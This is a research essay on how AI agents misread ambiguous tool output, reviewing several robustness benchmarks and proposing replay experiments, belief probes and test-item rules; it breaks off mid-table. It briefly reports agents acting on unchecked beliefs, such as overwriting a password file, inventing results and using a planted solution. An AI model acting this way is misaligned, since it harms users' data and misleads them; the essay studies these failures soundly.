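Wrong answers lower the same score whether the tool output was restructured, incomplete or false. If the output is restructured but still contains the correct duration, an agent that gets it wrong has misread the output. If the duration is missing, the agent can't find the correct answer of 22 minutes by reading more carefully. If the tool returns 35 minutes and nothing suggests an error, an agent that repeats this false figure has read the output correctly.

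#### Scoring and backtracking

To pass, an agent must choose the right tool, give it the right arguments and return the expected result. For runtime changes, it must also correctly judge, where relevant, whether the call succeeded, what kind of failure occurred and whether to try again.

When an agent fails, the scoring program identifies the observed error by working through a fixed list of checks, including whether the agent called a tool at all, chose the right one and gave it the correct arguments. The program then looks for an earlier cause. For each family of changes, it has one list of errors that the change should cause directly and another of errors that can follow from those. If the observed error is on the second list, the program traces it back to the earliest step that could have produced it.

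For example, an agent confused by similar names might pick `estimate_travel_time` and then fill in arguments to suit that tool. The observed error could be a wrong argument, but the program attributes it to the choice of tool, without using a language model.

Zheng and colleagues asked trained annotators to check 140 records without seeing the program's labels. Among the labels that could be compared, the annotators and the program agreed on 89.5% of the success labels and 81.4% of the causes.

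### Output changes did the most damage

On unaltered tasks, mean success was 0.979. The table gives the published mean for each family, along with averages calculated from the seven models' scores at each severity:

| What changed | Light | Medium | Heavy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.841 | 0.918 |
| User's request | 0.958 | 0.866 | 0.494 | 0.773 |
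| Runtime | 0.954 | 0.603 | 0.506 | 0.688 |
| Tool output | 0.620 | 0.528 | 0.216 | 0.455 |

Output changes were the hardest family for every model. Claude-sonnet-4-6 did best, with a success rate of 0.568, and deepseek-v4-flash did worst, with 0.319. But deepseek-v4-flash scored 0.750 on the unaltered tasks in this family, compared with at least 0.979 in the other three families, so the alterations don't explain all of its low score.

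The runtime family also tests how agents read tool output, since that output includes error text and status fields. More severe runtime changes were not always harder for agents. The success rate of gemini-2.5-flash was 0.431 with medium changes and 0.556 with heavy ones. Zheng and colleagues explain that an explicit failure can be easier to classify than an ambiguous mixture of stale and partial results.

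Combining two changes usually lowered success further. Across the five pairs of subtypes tested, mean success at medium severity was 0.448, compared with 0.621 for the harder change in each pair alone. The largest additional drops came from adding competing evidence to either confusable tools or a contradictory request.

#### Do the labels identify the cause?

To test the backtracking, the researchers took 98 failures and checked whether correcting the error at the step the program had identified as the cause would make the task succeed. It did in 71 cases (72.4%): all 48 with a single error, 23 of the 28 where one error had led to others, and none of the 22 with several independent errors. In the output family, correction worked in 96.1% of cases.

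That is weaker evidence of misreading than it appears. Interpreting the output is the agent's last step in these tasks, so correcting that step amounts to replacing a wrong final answer with the right one. The task would succeed whether the agent had misread a clear record or never received the information. The program labels 91.7% of the output failures "incorrect argument", which doesn't distinguish between these possibilities either.

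Two small trials with gpt-5.4-mini, on 30 tasks each, tested the labels more directly. The program had traced many failures with altered requests to the choice of tool. Zheng and colleagues told the model to reason step by step about the arguments rather than the choice of tool. As they expected, this didn't help, and the model still completed 21 tasks. For altered tool names, they added explicit aliases beside the new names, and the number of completed tasks rose from 21 to 30. This confirms where the problem was, but the aliases aren't much of a remedy because they largely undo the alteration. They ran no comparable trial for altered output.

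### When the answer is missing

Missing evidence was the hardest of the 14 subtypes, with a mean success rate of 0.142. It accounts for roughly 39% of all failures in the output family. Zheng and colleagues checked in two ways whether these tasks were still possible. They counted how many of the 144 tasks at least one model had solved, and they had a person judge whether the original answer was recoverable from the altered output in a sample of 60:

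| Severity | Solved by at least one model | Person could recover all or part of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 23 of 48 | 20 of 20 |
| Medium | 25 of 48 | 14 of 20 |
| Heavy | 1 of 48 | 7 of 20 |
| Total | 49 of 144 (34.0%) | 41 of 60 (68.3%) |

The researchers' conclusion that people recover missing evidence better than current models do is based on comparing two different measures. The 68.3% for people includes partial answers, while the best model's 27.8% gives no credit for them. In the metro example, a person who could recover only the distance would count towards the 68.3%, but an agent that reported only the distance would fail.

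The comparison may also be unfair to the people, because they judged the altered output alone. The models also had the user's request and other context, which might sometimes have supplied the missing information.

The simplest explanation for the failures on the heavy versions is that the alterations had removed most of the answers. A person could recover any of the answer in only 35% of the 20 sampled items (95% confidence interval about 18% to 57%), and seven models between them solved one task in 48. Even allowing for that uncertainty, it is hard to treat these failures as misreadings. An agent that replied "the record doesn't give a duration" would have read the output correctly and still scored zero.

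#### Is output handling the main bottleneck?

Zheng and colleagues call altered output the "dominant bottleneck" for the agents they tested. Without the missing-evidence tasks, the altered-output family's mean rises from 0.455 to about 0.56. It is still the lowest of the four families, but its gap with the runtime family shrinks from 0.23 to 0.13.

Some of the remaining output failures may also come from tasks without a recoverable answer. The researchers checked whether the answer was recoverable only in tasks with missing evidence, but a corrupted value can also be impossible to detect.

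The best evidence that agents misread tool output comes from structure noise. Renaming or moving a field shouldn't remove any information, yet success averaged only 0.460. Some of these failures could be scoring errors, for example if an agent gave the right values under the new field names but the program expected the old ones. But the annotators agreed with the program 89.5% of the time, which suggests that scoring errors alone are unlikely to explain a rate this low.

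The families are also hard to compare with each other, because "light" means something different in each. Replacing `get_weather` with another readable name is a light interface change, but nobody has established that it is as large a change as a light alteration to a tool's output, and there may be no common scale. The output changes tested hurt these agents more than the interface changes did, but that doesn't show that reading output is the weakest skill of agents in general, let alone that 54.5% of altered outputs lead to a misreading.

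### Keeping altered tasks solvable

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) altered either the user's messages or the tool output in existing benchmarks for customer service, everyday tasks such as food delivery, and searches that require several facts. It required from the start that every altered task remain solvable.

A language model writes the alterations. The researchers repeatedly revised its instructions to lower the performance of a reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible without making the tasks unsolvable. They then used the same instructions for all 24 models.

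This makes the comparison between models fairer but the size of the drop harder to interpret. Ordinary software output isn't chosen to cause the most trouble, so agents will probably do better with benign output than in these tests.

The paper illustrates the five kinds of altered output with a flight reservation that allows one bag. The scores in this table are GPT-5.2's success rates on online shopping tasks with the same kinds of alteration:

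| Kind of output | Example from the flight reservation | GPT-5.2's success on shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | One bag, economy class | 73.2% |
| Redundant | One bag, plus log numbers and timestamps | 66.7% |
| Misleading | One bag, plus a note that passengers can often bring more | 54.5% |
| Erroneous | Three bags, first class | 49.9% |
| Incomplete | One bag, with other fields and the closing bracket missing | 40.8% |
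| Failed call | "Service unavailable" | 34.8% |

The biggest drop came from "Service unavailable", the clearest message. It is hard to misread, so an agent that fails afterwards probably had no way to continue or gave up too soon. Wang and colleagues also found that failed calls did the most damage on average, which they attribute to the loss of information from the outside world.

The erroneous example may not be solvable, because nothing in the output suggests that the allowance of three bags is wrong. An agent can solve the task only if another source gives the right number and the agent has a reason to look there. The researchers describe solvability as a strict requirement but don't report having people check it.

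The misleading note is a better test of reading. The record lists this passenger's allowance as one bag, and the note describes what usually happens to other people. An agent that promises a second bag has confused the usual outcome with this passenger's allowance. In a related finding, Wang and colleagues report that models that reason at length before answering often treated irrelevant or misleading text as important and built a logical-looking explanation around it. They don't say how often this happened.

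#### Altered output against altered requests

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are much more sensitive to altered output than to altered requests, but averages of their published scores suggest that this depends on the task. In customer service, success fell from 0.64 on the original tasks to 0.56 with altered requests and 0.42 with altered output. On the everyday tasks, it fell almost equally, from 0.41 to 0.33 with altered requests and 0.32 with altered output.

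False values in tool output lowered GPT-5.2's success by 23 points on shopping tasks but by only half a point on airline tasks. Perhaps the altered values mattered less in the airline tasks, or the agent could check them elsewhere.

The detailed results also contain inconsistencies, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure. GPT-4.1's success rate on unaltered delivery tasks is 38.0% in the table for altered requests but 48.6% in the table for altered output, so the choice of baseline could create or hide a ten-point drop. In another set of everyday tasks, adding redundant information left the scores of all 16 listed models unchanged to the decimal place, which is very unlikely if the researchers reran the tasks.

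### A benchmark where "observation" means something else

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict both of these studies. In its tests, changing what an agent observes lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points on average.

The contradiction comes from how Zhou and colleagues use the word "observation". They sort 22 kinds of change by their place in a formal model of decision-making, the kind researchers use for a robot that can't tell two halls apart. Their observation changes are typos in the user's request and rewordings of the request, the tool descriptions and the parameter descriptions. None of these alters what a tool returns. The small drop agrees with ToolRobustBench, where agents also coped well with reworded tool descriptions.

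The benchmark contains 199 short tasks, and the researchers tested 21 models on them, mostly open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The other categories caused larger drops:

- Adding duplicate or similar tools usually cost 10 to 20 points.
- Misleading information about a tool's cost or speed cost about 40 points.
- Errors returned after the agent's first call cost about 30 points.

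Only the last category, "transition", involves tool output. The harness intercepts the agent's first call and returns one of six fixed error messages. The agent then gets one more turn and scores only if it makes the correct call on that turn.

This rule suits some messages better than others. Trying again is reasonable after a timeout. But in another message, the service rejects the call because the credentials are "invalid or expired". An agent that reads this correctly has good reason to stop and tell the user, and the benchmark gives it no credit for doing so. The same is partly true of the message that the agent has made too many requests, because an immediate retry could use up another request.

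The results for OpenAI's o4-mini fit this explanation. It scored 0.709 on the original tasks and between 0.523 and 0.668 after a timeout, a server error, an unreadable response or a response in the wrong format. It scored only 0.095 after the message about credentials and 0.070 after the one about too many requests. Leaving out those two messages reduces its average drop from 28 points to 10. Much of the apparent failure to handle errors may therefore be a sensible response to a clear message.

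The researchers' own count of failures is consistent with this, though it comes from a different model. A version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to use tools failed 808 of these tests. In 47% of the failures it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later instead. Zhou and colleagues then trained the same base model on tasks with altered requests and tool descriptions but no error messages. Failures fell to 702, and the share of failures without a second call fell to 34.2%. They describe the result as a more persistent habit of retrying, and it doesn't show that the model understood the messages better.

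All six are also explicit error messages. The researchers list several harder cases as future work, including tools that return plausible but wrong data, report success without changing anything, or return an out-of-date result. These cases are much closer to the ambiguous output that agents get in practice.

### Rules for building test items

None of these three benchmarks was designed to measure how often agents misread benign, ambiguous output, but their weaknesses suggest how to build one that does. The constructed test item below builds on the earlier Git example, in which the line `D  .env` can appear whether the password file was deleted or is still on the disk.

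An agent has to make sure that a project has a `.env` file and create one from a template if it is missing. In one version of the item, the file is still on the disk, but Git ignores it. The agent runs `git status --short` and gets:

```
D  .env
```

Tests should use real program output, which researchers can get by setting up a repository, running the command and saving what it prints. A language model asked to invent ambiguous output may write something Git would never print. A working repository also gives consistent results for follow-up commands. If researchers only edit the text of Git's status line, an agent that runs `ls .env` may get a result that contradicts it.

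Real bug reports and accidents are a good source of test items. Zhou and colleagues linked each kind of change to a reported software problem or a published study. When they reread the reports, two described something else, so they replaced those two.

**Each test item should list both readings and what the agent should do under each.** Here, the agent should create a new `.env` if the old one is gone and leave the old one alone if it is still there, so the correct next step is to check whether it exists. If both readings lead to the same action, the item should be removed from the test.

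The item needs a version for each reading of the status line. In the other version, the status line is identical, but someone has deleted `.env` from both Git and the disk. Without this version, an agent that never creates files would pass every time. Zhu and colleagues paired their booking and refund tasks in the same way. The grader can then compare the final contents of `.env` with the expected contents in each version, and the log will show whether the agent checked or guessed correctly.

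**People who know the format should confirm the answer.** At least two should work independently, with exactly what the agent will have: the request, the earlier outputs and the text as the harness displays it. Each should give the complete answer, because counting partial answers made the recoverability check in ToolRobustBench hard to interpret.

The experts' answers also show whether the item tests knowledge of the format or the habit of checking. For the `.env` item, the experts should agree that the line fits both states and name a command that would distinguish the two. If they can't agree, or no available command would settle the question, a mistake on the item should not count as a reading error.

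**Include an unambiguous twin.** The twin has the same task, the same files and the same correct result, but its output allows only one reading. For the version where `.env` is still on the disk, removing the rule that tells Git to ignore the file is enough. Git then prints:

```
D  .env
?? .env
```

The second line shows that an untracked file called `.env` exists, so the agent can leave it alone without another check. Both outputs come from Git and differ by one short line. A much longer twin, or one that explained the situation in full sentences, would also change how easy the output was to notice and follow.

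If an agent also overwrites the passwords in the unambiguous twin, it has a problem that the ambiguity didn't cause. It may not know Git's codes, or it may have planned badly. Researchers can estimate how many failures the ambiguity caused by comparing results across many such pairs, provided they run each version several times and report the two success rates separately.

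## Separating reading errors from planning errors by experiment

An unambiguous twin shows how many failures disappear when the output is clear. But the agent may make different choices in each version before it reaches that output. To avoid this problem, the researcher can replay a single run. The researcher pauses the run after a tool finishes but before the model receives the output, saves its full state, and continues from that point several times with different versions of the output.

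### Three versions of one output

The saved state has to include the conversation, the files and the shell's current folder and settings. Experimenters can't restore a live web service to an earlier state, so the tools need to run locally or in a simulation. Each continuation gets its own copy of the files.

The table shows the three versions for two earlier examples, the file called `archive` and the ignored `.env` file:

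| Version | `ls -l` | `git status --short` |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | `-rw------- 1 ana ana 5120 Dec 4 10:02 archive` | `D  .env` |
| Clarified output | "Name: archive. Type: ordinary file. Links: 1. Owner: ana, who alone can read and write it. Group: ana. Size: 5,120 bytes. Changed: Dec 4, 10:02." | "The next commit will no longer contain .env. This line does not show whether .env is on the disk." |
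| Plain statement | "archive is an ordinary file." | ".env is on the disk." |

The clarified output contains the same information as the raw output, including details that don't matter for the task. The plain statement gives the true state, which the researcher knows from setting up the test. All three appear where tool output normally appears, because an agent might treat a message from the user as an instruction.

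The difference in the agent's error rate between raw and clarified output measures how much the format contributes to errors. If an agent consistently overwrites `archive` after the raw listing but not after the clarified one, over many repeats, the format caused the overwrite.

The difference between the agent's results with clarified output and with the plain statement measures how much its performance suffers when it still has to find something out. For the listing, the difference should be close to zero, because both versions identify `archive` as a file. The Git line doesn't establish the state of the disk, however it is worded, so a large difference there means that the agent often acts without checking.

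Some runs will fail even with the plain statement. Misreading this output can't explain those failures, unless the agent misread or disbelieved the statement too. The agent may have planned badly, written the wrong command or misread a later output, which is still raw. Scoring only the next action rules out misreadings of later outputs, but it also penalizes agents that would have noticed their mistake and recovered.

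### Asking the agent what it believes

The replay shows which change helps, but not what the agent believed. A belief probe is a direct question about this, put to the agent after it receives the output and before it acts. For the listing, the question could be "Is `archive` a folder, an ordinary file, or does the output not settle this?" The last option matters because, for `D  .env`, the correct answer is that the line doesn't settle the question.

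The agent's answer helps sort the failures, as does the written comparison used to label failed runs. An agent that answers "folder" has misread the listing, while one that answers "ordinary file" and then overwrites it made its mistake after reading the listing.

It is best to ask the question in a separate copy of the run, without tools, and then discard that copy. The scored run continues without the question.

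### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent attempts 200 tasks from saved states, once with raw output and once with clarified output. It completes 120 with the raw output and 152 with the clarified output:

| | Passes with clarified output | Fails with clarified output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with raw output | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| Fails with raw output | 38 | 42 | 80 |
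| Total | 152 | 48 | 200 |

Clarifying the output changed 38 tasks from fail to pass and 6 from pass to fail. The net gain is 32 tasks, or 40% of the 80 raw failures.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this. It ignores the 156 tasks with the same result both times. If the format made no difference, the other 44 should split about evenly between the two directions. With *b* changes from fail to pass and *c* from pass to fail, the statistic with a continuity correction is:

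χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (|38 − 6| − 1)² / 44 = 961 / 44 ≈ 21.8

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value this high only about three times in a million. Success rose by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 22), an effect size that the test itself doesn't give.

Running each task several times gives a better estimate, but three runs of 200 tasks are not 600 independent pairs, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. *Harness or Model?* treats a McNemar test on individual runs as supplementary for this reason and calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks.

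Now suppose 170 tasks succeed with the plain statement. Clarifying the format reduced the 80 raw failures by 32, and stating the truth reduced them by another 18, leaving 30. These are net changes, so we can't tell from them which tasks failed because of the format.

#### Why the probe gives a different number

Suppose the belief probe finds a wrong belief in 44 of the 80 raw failures, or 55%. This is consistent with the replay's 40%, because the probe counts failures in which a wrong belief was present, while the replay measures the drop in failures when the output is clearer.

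Suppose that 29 of the 44 agents with a wrong belief pass when the output is clarified, as do 9 of the 36 without a wrong belief. Together, these would account for the 38 changes from fail to pass.

The other 15 agents with a wrong belief still fail. Some may misread the clarified text as well, and others may read it correctly but fail because their plan was also bad. The 9 agents without a wrong belief may have passed by luck, or because the clearer text reminded them to do something. After subtracting the 6 tasks that changed from pass to fail, the net gain is 44 − 15 + 9 − 6 = 32.

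The researcher should also probe the 120 successful runs. If wrong beliefs are nearly as common there as in the failed runs, they may do little harm in these tasks. The researcher can't learn this from shares based on logs of failed runs.

### A replay with a geochemistry simulator

In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) used a replay to study agents whose harness saves long results to a file. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry and always gives the same result for the same input. PHREEQC's report prints values with as many digits as the answer options. An agent can also make PHREEQC write chosen values, with more digits, to a separate file.

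In one condition, the tool returned the report itself. In another, it returned a table of contents, and the agent had to choose which sections to open.

For the replay, the researchers took GPT-5.2's runs on 131 questions with numerical answers and stopped each at its first successful simulation. They rebuilt the files and the conversation, then continued each run three times with the report and three times with the table of contents. The agent could read files and answer but couldn't run another simulation. It answered correctly in 280 of 393 continuations with the report (71.2%) and 243 of 393 with the table of contents (61.8%), a difference of 9.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 4.6 to 14.5).

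Some agents had set up the wrong simulation before their run stopped, which lowered both scores. On the 84 questions where the saved report contained the correct value, accuracy was 93.7% with the report and 83.7% with the table of contents.

#### Where the agents lost accuracy

The researchers also reran all 11,007 simulations from their full runs and searched every tool result the agents had received. These checks showed, for each numerical question, whether the agent had computed the correct value, whether that value appeared in a tool result it received, and whether it then chose the right answer. No person or language model had to judge the runs.

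The table gives GPT-5.2's results. Each of the last two columns counts only the runs that passed the previous stage:

| What the tool returned | Never opened the report | Computed the value | Received it | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Table of contents | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| Table of contents, with a reminder to round correctly | 55.1% | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% |
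| Table of contents, with an instruction to answer from the report | 0% | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% |

The agent computed the correct value about equally often in every condition. The biggest loss came at the end, when the agent had received the value but still chose the wrong answer. In most runs with the table of contents, it skipped the report and read the file it had defined itself. On one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and GPT-5.1's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750.

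That is a rounding error, and the number was clear. But reminding the agent to round correctly didn't help, while telling it to use the report raised accuracy at the last stage to about 99%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss in accuracy comes from the agent's choice of which file to answer from. Seeing the report's value isn't always enough, though. When GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 received both that value and one with more digits that matched a wrong option when truncated, they answered correctly in only 3 of 12 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 32 of 33.

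The runs also include a clear misreading. When asked which mineral had dissolved the most, an agent chose talc because the output it received listed 23.333 mol of talc, but that was the amount present at the end. The full report lists the change in a separate column, which the agent saw when it received the report directly.

This experiment changes more than the format, because an agent with a table of contents has to take an extra step to get the information. The 9.4-point loss is therefore due to how the output is delivered, and misreading accounts for only part of it.

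#### Why final scores can mislead

GPT-5.4's accuracy over all runs differed by only 0.2 points between the table of contents and the report. But with the table of contents, it skipped the report in 41.8% of runs and made the same errors at the last stage. It also set up the right simulation somewhat more often in that condition, which hid the loss from those errors. Telling it to answer from the report raised its accuracy by about 8 points. An unchanged score therefore doesn't prove that a change in output had no effect.

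Individual changes from pass to fail can mislead too. The researchers reviewed 24 questions that GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 had answered correctly with the report and incorrectly with the table of contents. The way the agent received the report had caused only 7 of these failures. Another 15 came from setting up the wrong simulation, and 2 from mistakes the agent made after it had the correct value. Each attempt was a full run from scratch, so much of the variation had nothing to do with the output. Likewise, some of the 38 tasks in the worked example would have passed on a second try with the raw output.

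### Testing planning on its own

Failures that remain after a plain statement include planning errors, but also badly written commands and later misreadings. A test with no tool output to misread gives a cleaner measure of planning. In 1,109 of the 4,209 cases in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, the model receives a request and a list of tools and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. A language model judged GPT-5's plan correct in 74.5% of these cases and GPT-4o's in 19.5%.

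Another 900 cases test planning partway through a task. Every model receives the same record of an earlier run, including the tool outputs, and chooses the next one to three actions. Because the record is fixed, a bad choice can't change later outputs. But the model still has to read the outputs in the record, and none of the benchmark's six error categories covers misreading them. The judge would probably label a misread result as a logic error or a hallucination. A researcher could isolate planning better by replacing the tool outputs with plain statements of what they show.

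All 12 models scored higher on these cases (57.6% for GPT-4o) than on complete plans. This doesn't mean the models read tool output well, because choosing the next few actions is easier than planning a whole task.

The benchmark also includes an experiment that changes the plan but not the tools. Three models wrote plans for 400 tasks in two simulated environments. The agent carried out each plan either as written or after one round of criticism and revision. Revision raised similarity to the correct run by 3.4 to 5.5 points in one environment and average reward by 0.03 to 0.07 in the other, so planning errors had caused some of the losses. However, the criticism came from Gemini 3 Pro, which had guidance that the tested models lacked. It was instructed not to reveal the answer, but its criticism could still have included helpful hints.

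Another approach is to replace the planner with a script that always plans correctly. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) compared such a script with Llama-3 on a simulated robot arm. When the faults were in the sensor, the grip or the arm's reach, both planners succeeded in the same 33 of 60 runs, so better planning would not have prevented the failures. This method works for moving a block on a table, but writing a script that plans correctly for every computer task would be much harder.

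### Partial evidence can be worse than none

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models use information worked out for them. Their test questions describe small worlds with fixed rules, such as planes carrying packages between cities. One type, called "reach", is about which facts can ever become true.

The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, different amounts of evidence for these questions. Its accuracy was 55.4% with no evidence, 36.9% with a partial list of the facts that could become true, and 70.0% with a complete list. The researchers had predicted that accuracy would rise steadily as they added evidence.

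The partial list contained about half of all the facts, those that take relatively few steps to bring about. A fact missing from it might be impossible or might just take more steps. A model that treats the list as complete will label many possible facts impossible, much as an agent that sees a shortened file listing may conclude that a file doesn't exist. This would explain the drop, although the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

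Irrelevant text of the same length made no clear difference, while a false list lowered accuracy by about 23 points, so the length of the prompt wasn't the cause. A second model, Gemma-4-12B, showed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points with partial evidence and rose by 14.7 with the complete list. But complete evidence didn't help with every type of question. Qwen's accuracy at identifying facts that must be true at some point in every successful plan was 53.8% without the evidence and 52.3% with it.

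In the replay design, a clarified output that accidentally omits something may do more harm than the original. A researcher who then finds no improvement could wrongly conclude that the original format was not a problem.

A pilot test in the same study comes closer to comparing raw and clarified output. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen the complete evidence either as JSON or as a bulleted list in ordinary language. Qwen answered 43.3% of the questions correctly with JSON and 52.2% with the list. The test used only about 200 questions per format, so chance could account for part of the difference.

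### What can distort the results

#### The question can change the answer

Asking the agent whether `archive` is a file or a folder suggests that the difference matters. The agent may look at the listing again, notice the hyphen and correct a mistake it would otherwise have acted on. If it does, the probe will find too few wrong beliefs. Asking in a separate copy of the run keeps the question from affecting the main run, but the question can still change the copy's answer.

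A researcher can measure this effect by letting some of the runs questioned about `archive` continue, then comparing them with runs that get no question and runs that get an unrelated one, such as how many commands the agent has run. If only the runs questioned about `archive` do better, that question is making the agent look again.

Self-review could also do harm. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, six models reviewed their own choice of next steps, with or without a list of common errors to look for. Accuracy fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

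#### The plain statement can do too much

"`archive` is an ordinary file" describes only the current state. "`archive` is the renamed report" adds a fact that the listing doesn't contain, and "`archive` is a file, so create the folder under another name" includes part of the plan. An agent given either of the last two statements may succeed for reasons unrelated to reading.

Huang and colleagues followed a useful rule in their experiment: "Evidence is injected, never the verdict." The repair check in ToolRobustBench did not follow this rule, because correcting the agent's last step meant supplying the right answer.

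Even a properly limited statement is short and easy to notice, while the same fact in the raw output may be one character in a long listing. The researcher could control for text length by giving some agents a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length, and could test how much prominence matters by placing the plain statement in the middle of a long output.

#### Reading and planning affect each other

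Suppose an agent succeeds only if it both reads the output correctly and plans correctly, and that these are independent. In an invented case, it reads raw output correctly 75% of the time and clarified output 95% of the time, and it plans correctly 80% of the time. Its success rates are then:

| | Agent's own plan | Perfect plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% | 75% |
| Clarified output | 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% | 95% |

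Clarifying the output adds 16 points when the agent uses its own plan and 20 when it has a perfect plan, although the agent reads equally well in both cases. The gains differ because some runs contain both kinds of error and still fail when only one is fixed. For the same reason, improving both the output and the plan adds 35 points, which is more than the sum of the separate gains from better output (16) and better planning (15).

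Reading and planning errors probably aren't independent in practice. An agent whose plan needs a folder called `archive` may be more likely to assume that `archive` in a listing is a folder. Testing all four combinations of output and plan would show how much the effect of clearer output depends on the plan.

#### The condition may never occur

A test of shorter output limits shows nothing if no output reaches the limit. The truncation test in *Harness or Model?* may have had this problem, but its logs weren't sufficient to tell. The test covered only 12 tasks with two models, each run once at the lower limit. The estimated effect on cost ranged from a 19% saving to a 6% increase for one model, and from a 20% saving to a 53% increase for the other. The runs also took place on a different day from the main experiment, with fewer tasks running at once.

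With so few runs, the test could have missed a real effect even if the limit had applied every time. An earlier version of the paper treated the lack of a clear change as evidence that truncation did not explain the cost. The revised version withdraws that conclusion and recommends logging each output's full length and whether the harness shortened it.

An experimental condition can also be weaker than intended. Joy set the robot's sensor to lag by about 0.6, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. But the simulation had recorded only half a second of history when the planner requested data, so the actual lag was 0.5 seconds every time, even in the runs meant to test "high" lag.

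Even when the condition occurs, it may affect only some runs. If a quarter of the tasks produce output above the length limit, and truncation lowers the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points, the average over all tasks falls by only 5 points. Replaying from a saved state avoids this dilution because the researcher can start each run just after the tool has returned the ambiguous output.

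### Does one model have separate steps?

A language model has no known point where reading ends and planning begins. The same network processes the tool output, the request and any earlier plans together, so an error may not belong to just one step.

The best evidence that experiments can separate reading errors from planning errors comes from changes that affect one part of an agent's behaviour and leave another alone. In the PHEEQC experiment, changing how GPT-5.2 received the report barely affected how often it computed the correct value, but clearly affected how often it used that value. Huang's group found something similar within planning. Their statistical analysis suggested two abilities, working out the effects of individual actions and working out everything that can happen in a world. Complete evidence raised the estimate of the second ability and had no detectable effect on the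 first. Neither ability is reading, but the same kind of analysis could test whether clarifying tool output improves reading and leaves planning unchanged.

The researchers also found some evidence inside the models by training a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether a proposed answer was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the model's own answers. In 32% of cases, the classifier was right and the model was wrong. So a model may contain the correct information and fail to use it, just as an agent might register that `archive` is a file and then treat it as a folder. An agent's answer to a belief probe may therefore not match the information that guides its next action.

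But the model doesn't necessarily use the information that a classifier can extract from it. Huang's group expected complete evidence to help most with questions where the classifier had found no correct internal answer. Complete evidence corrected 14.3% of those, and 12.2% of the questions where the model seemed to have the right answer internally but hadn't given it. These rates were statistically indistinguishable. If the classifier had identified two distinct kinds of failure, a larger difference would be likely.

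The replay is useful even if reading and planning aren't separate steps inside the model. Repeated runs can show whether clearer output would have prevented a failure, because this is a question about the agent's behaviour. Saying that 40% of failures "are" reading errors also assumes that each failure belongs to a single step. If reading and planning strongly affect each other, it is more accurate to say only that clearer output reduced failures by 40%.

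### Giving the agent more time to think

A researcher can also replay the saved state and vary how much the agent reasons before its next action. If the agent succeeds after reasoning longer about the raw output, that output already contained the information it needed. If longer reasoning helps only after the researcher clarifies the output, the agent probably misread the original.

Evidence from image tasks suggests that extra reasoning does little to reduce some reading errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its strictest score is the chance that a model gets 16 answers right in a row, four for each of four similar questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased this score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following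 tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks.

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers from the 18 models tested. A language model labeled the causes of the errors. A second model put the share at 72%, and its labels matched the first model's in 84% of cases, but people only spot-checked the labels. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which used a different set of visual tasks, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things the image doesn't show, and 5% to faulty logic.

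These results may not carry over to command output. A model can miss a small detail when it processes an image, and thinking longer won't necessarily recover it. But the hyphen at the start of a listing is part of the text, so the model can reread it, and extra reasoning should help more. This fits the earlier finding that a larger reasoning budget made gpt-oss-120b use a planted solution more often. However, Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes led models to trust a misleading note.

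Kelly and colleagues also describe errors that are closer to misreading text. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the actual question different. An agent that expects `a/` in a diff to be a label can make the same kind of mistake when `a` is a real folder. In another 42 cases, mostly from smaller models, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Someone who saw only the final answer could easily mistake this for a misreading.

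Models also differ in how much they benefit from extra reasoning. On the same 16-answer score over all the questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 18 to 20 points lower at low effort, while Gemini 4 Neon's score hardly changed. A small improvement after longer reasoning could therefore mean that the agent can't read the output, or that the model gains little from it on any task. Running the clarified version at both levels of effort helps distinguish these two explanations.

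## Scoring what an agent does when output is unclear

A false belief does no damage until the agent acts on it. If an agent wrongly concludes from `D  .env` that the password file is gone, the passwords are safe until the agent writes a new `.env` over the existing one. Telling the user that the file is gone is also an action, because the user may rely on that statement.

Most benchmarks grade only the final result, which encourages guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that if a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" is never the best reply, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it lists give no credit for that reply. The same applies to agents. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number can score as well as one that looked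 it up.

### A score for each response

An agent that receives ambiguous output can check further, ask the user, abstain, act on one interpretation, or invent a result. Abstaining means not acting and saying what is unclear. Inventing a result means stating something as fact when no output supports it.

How good each response is depends on whether the agent could have settled the question itself and whether the action is reversible. The scores in this table are illustrative:

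| Response | Check possible, reversible action | Check possible, permanent action | No check possible, reversible action | No check possible, permanent action |
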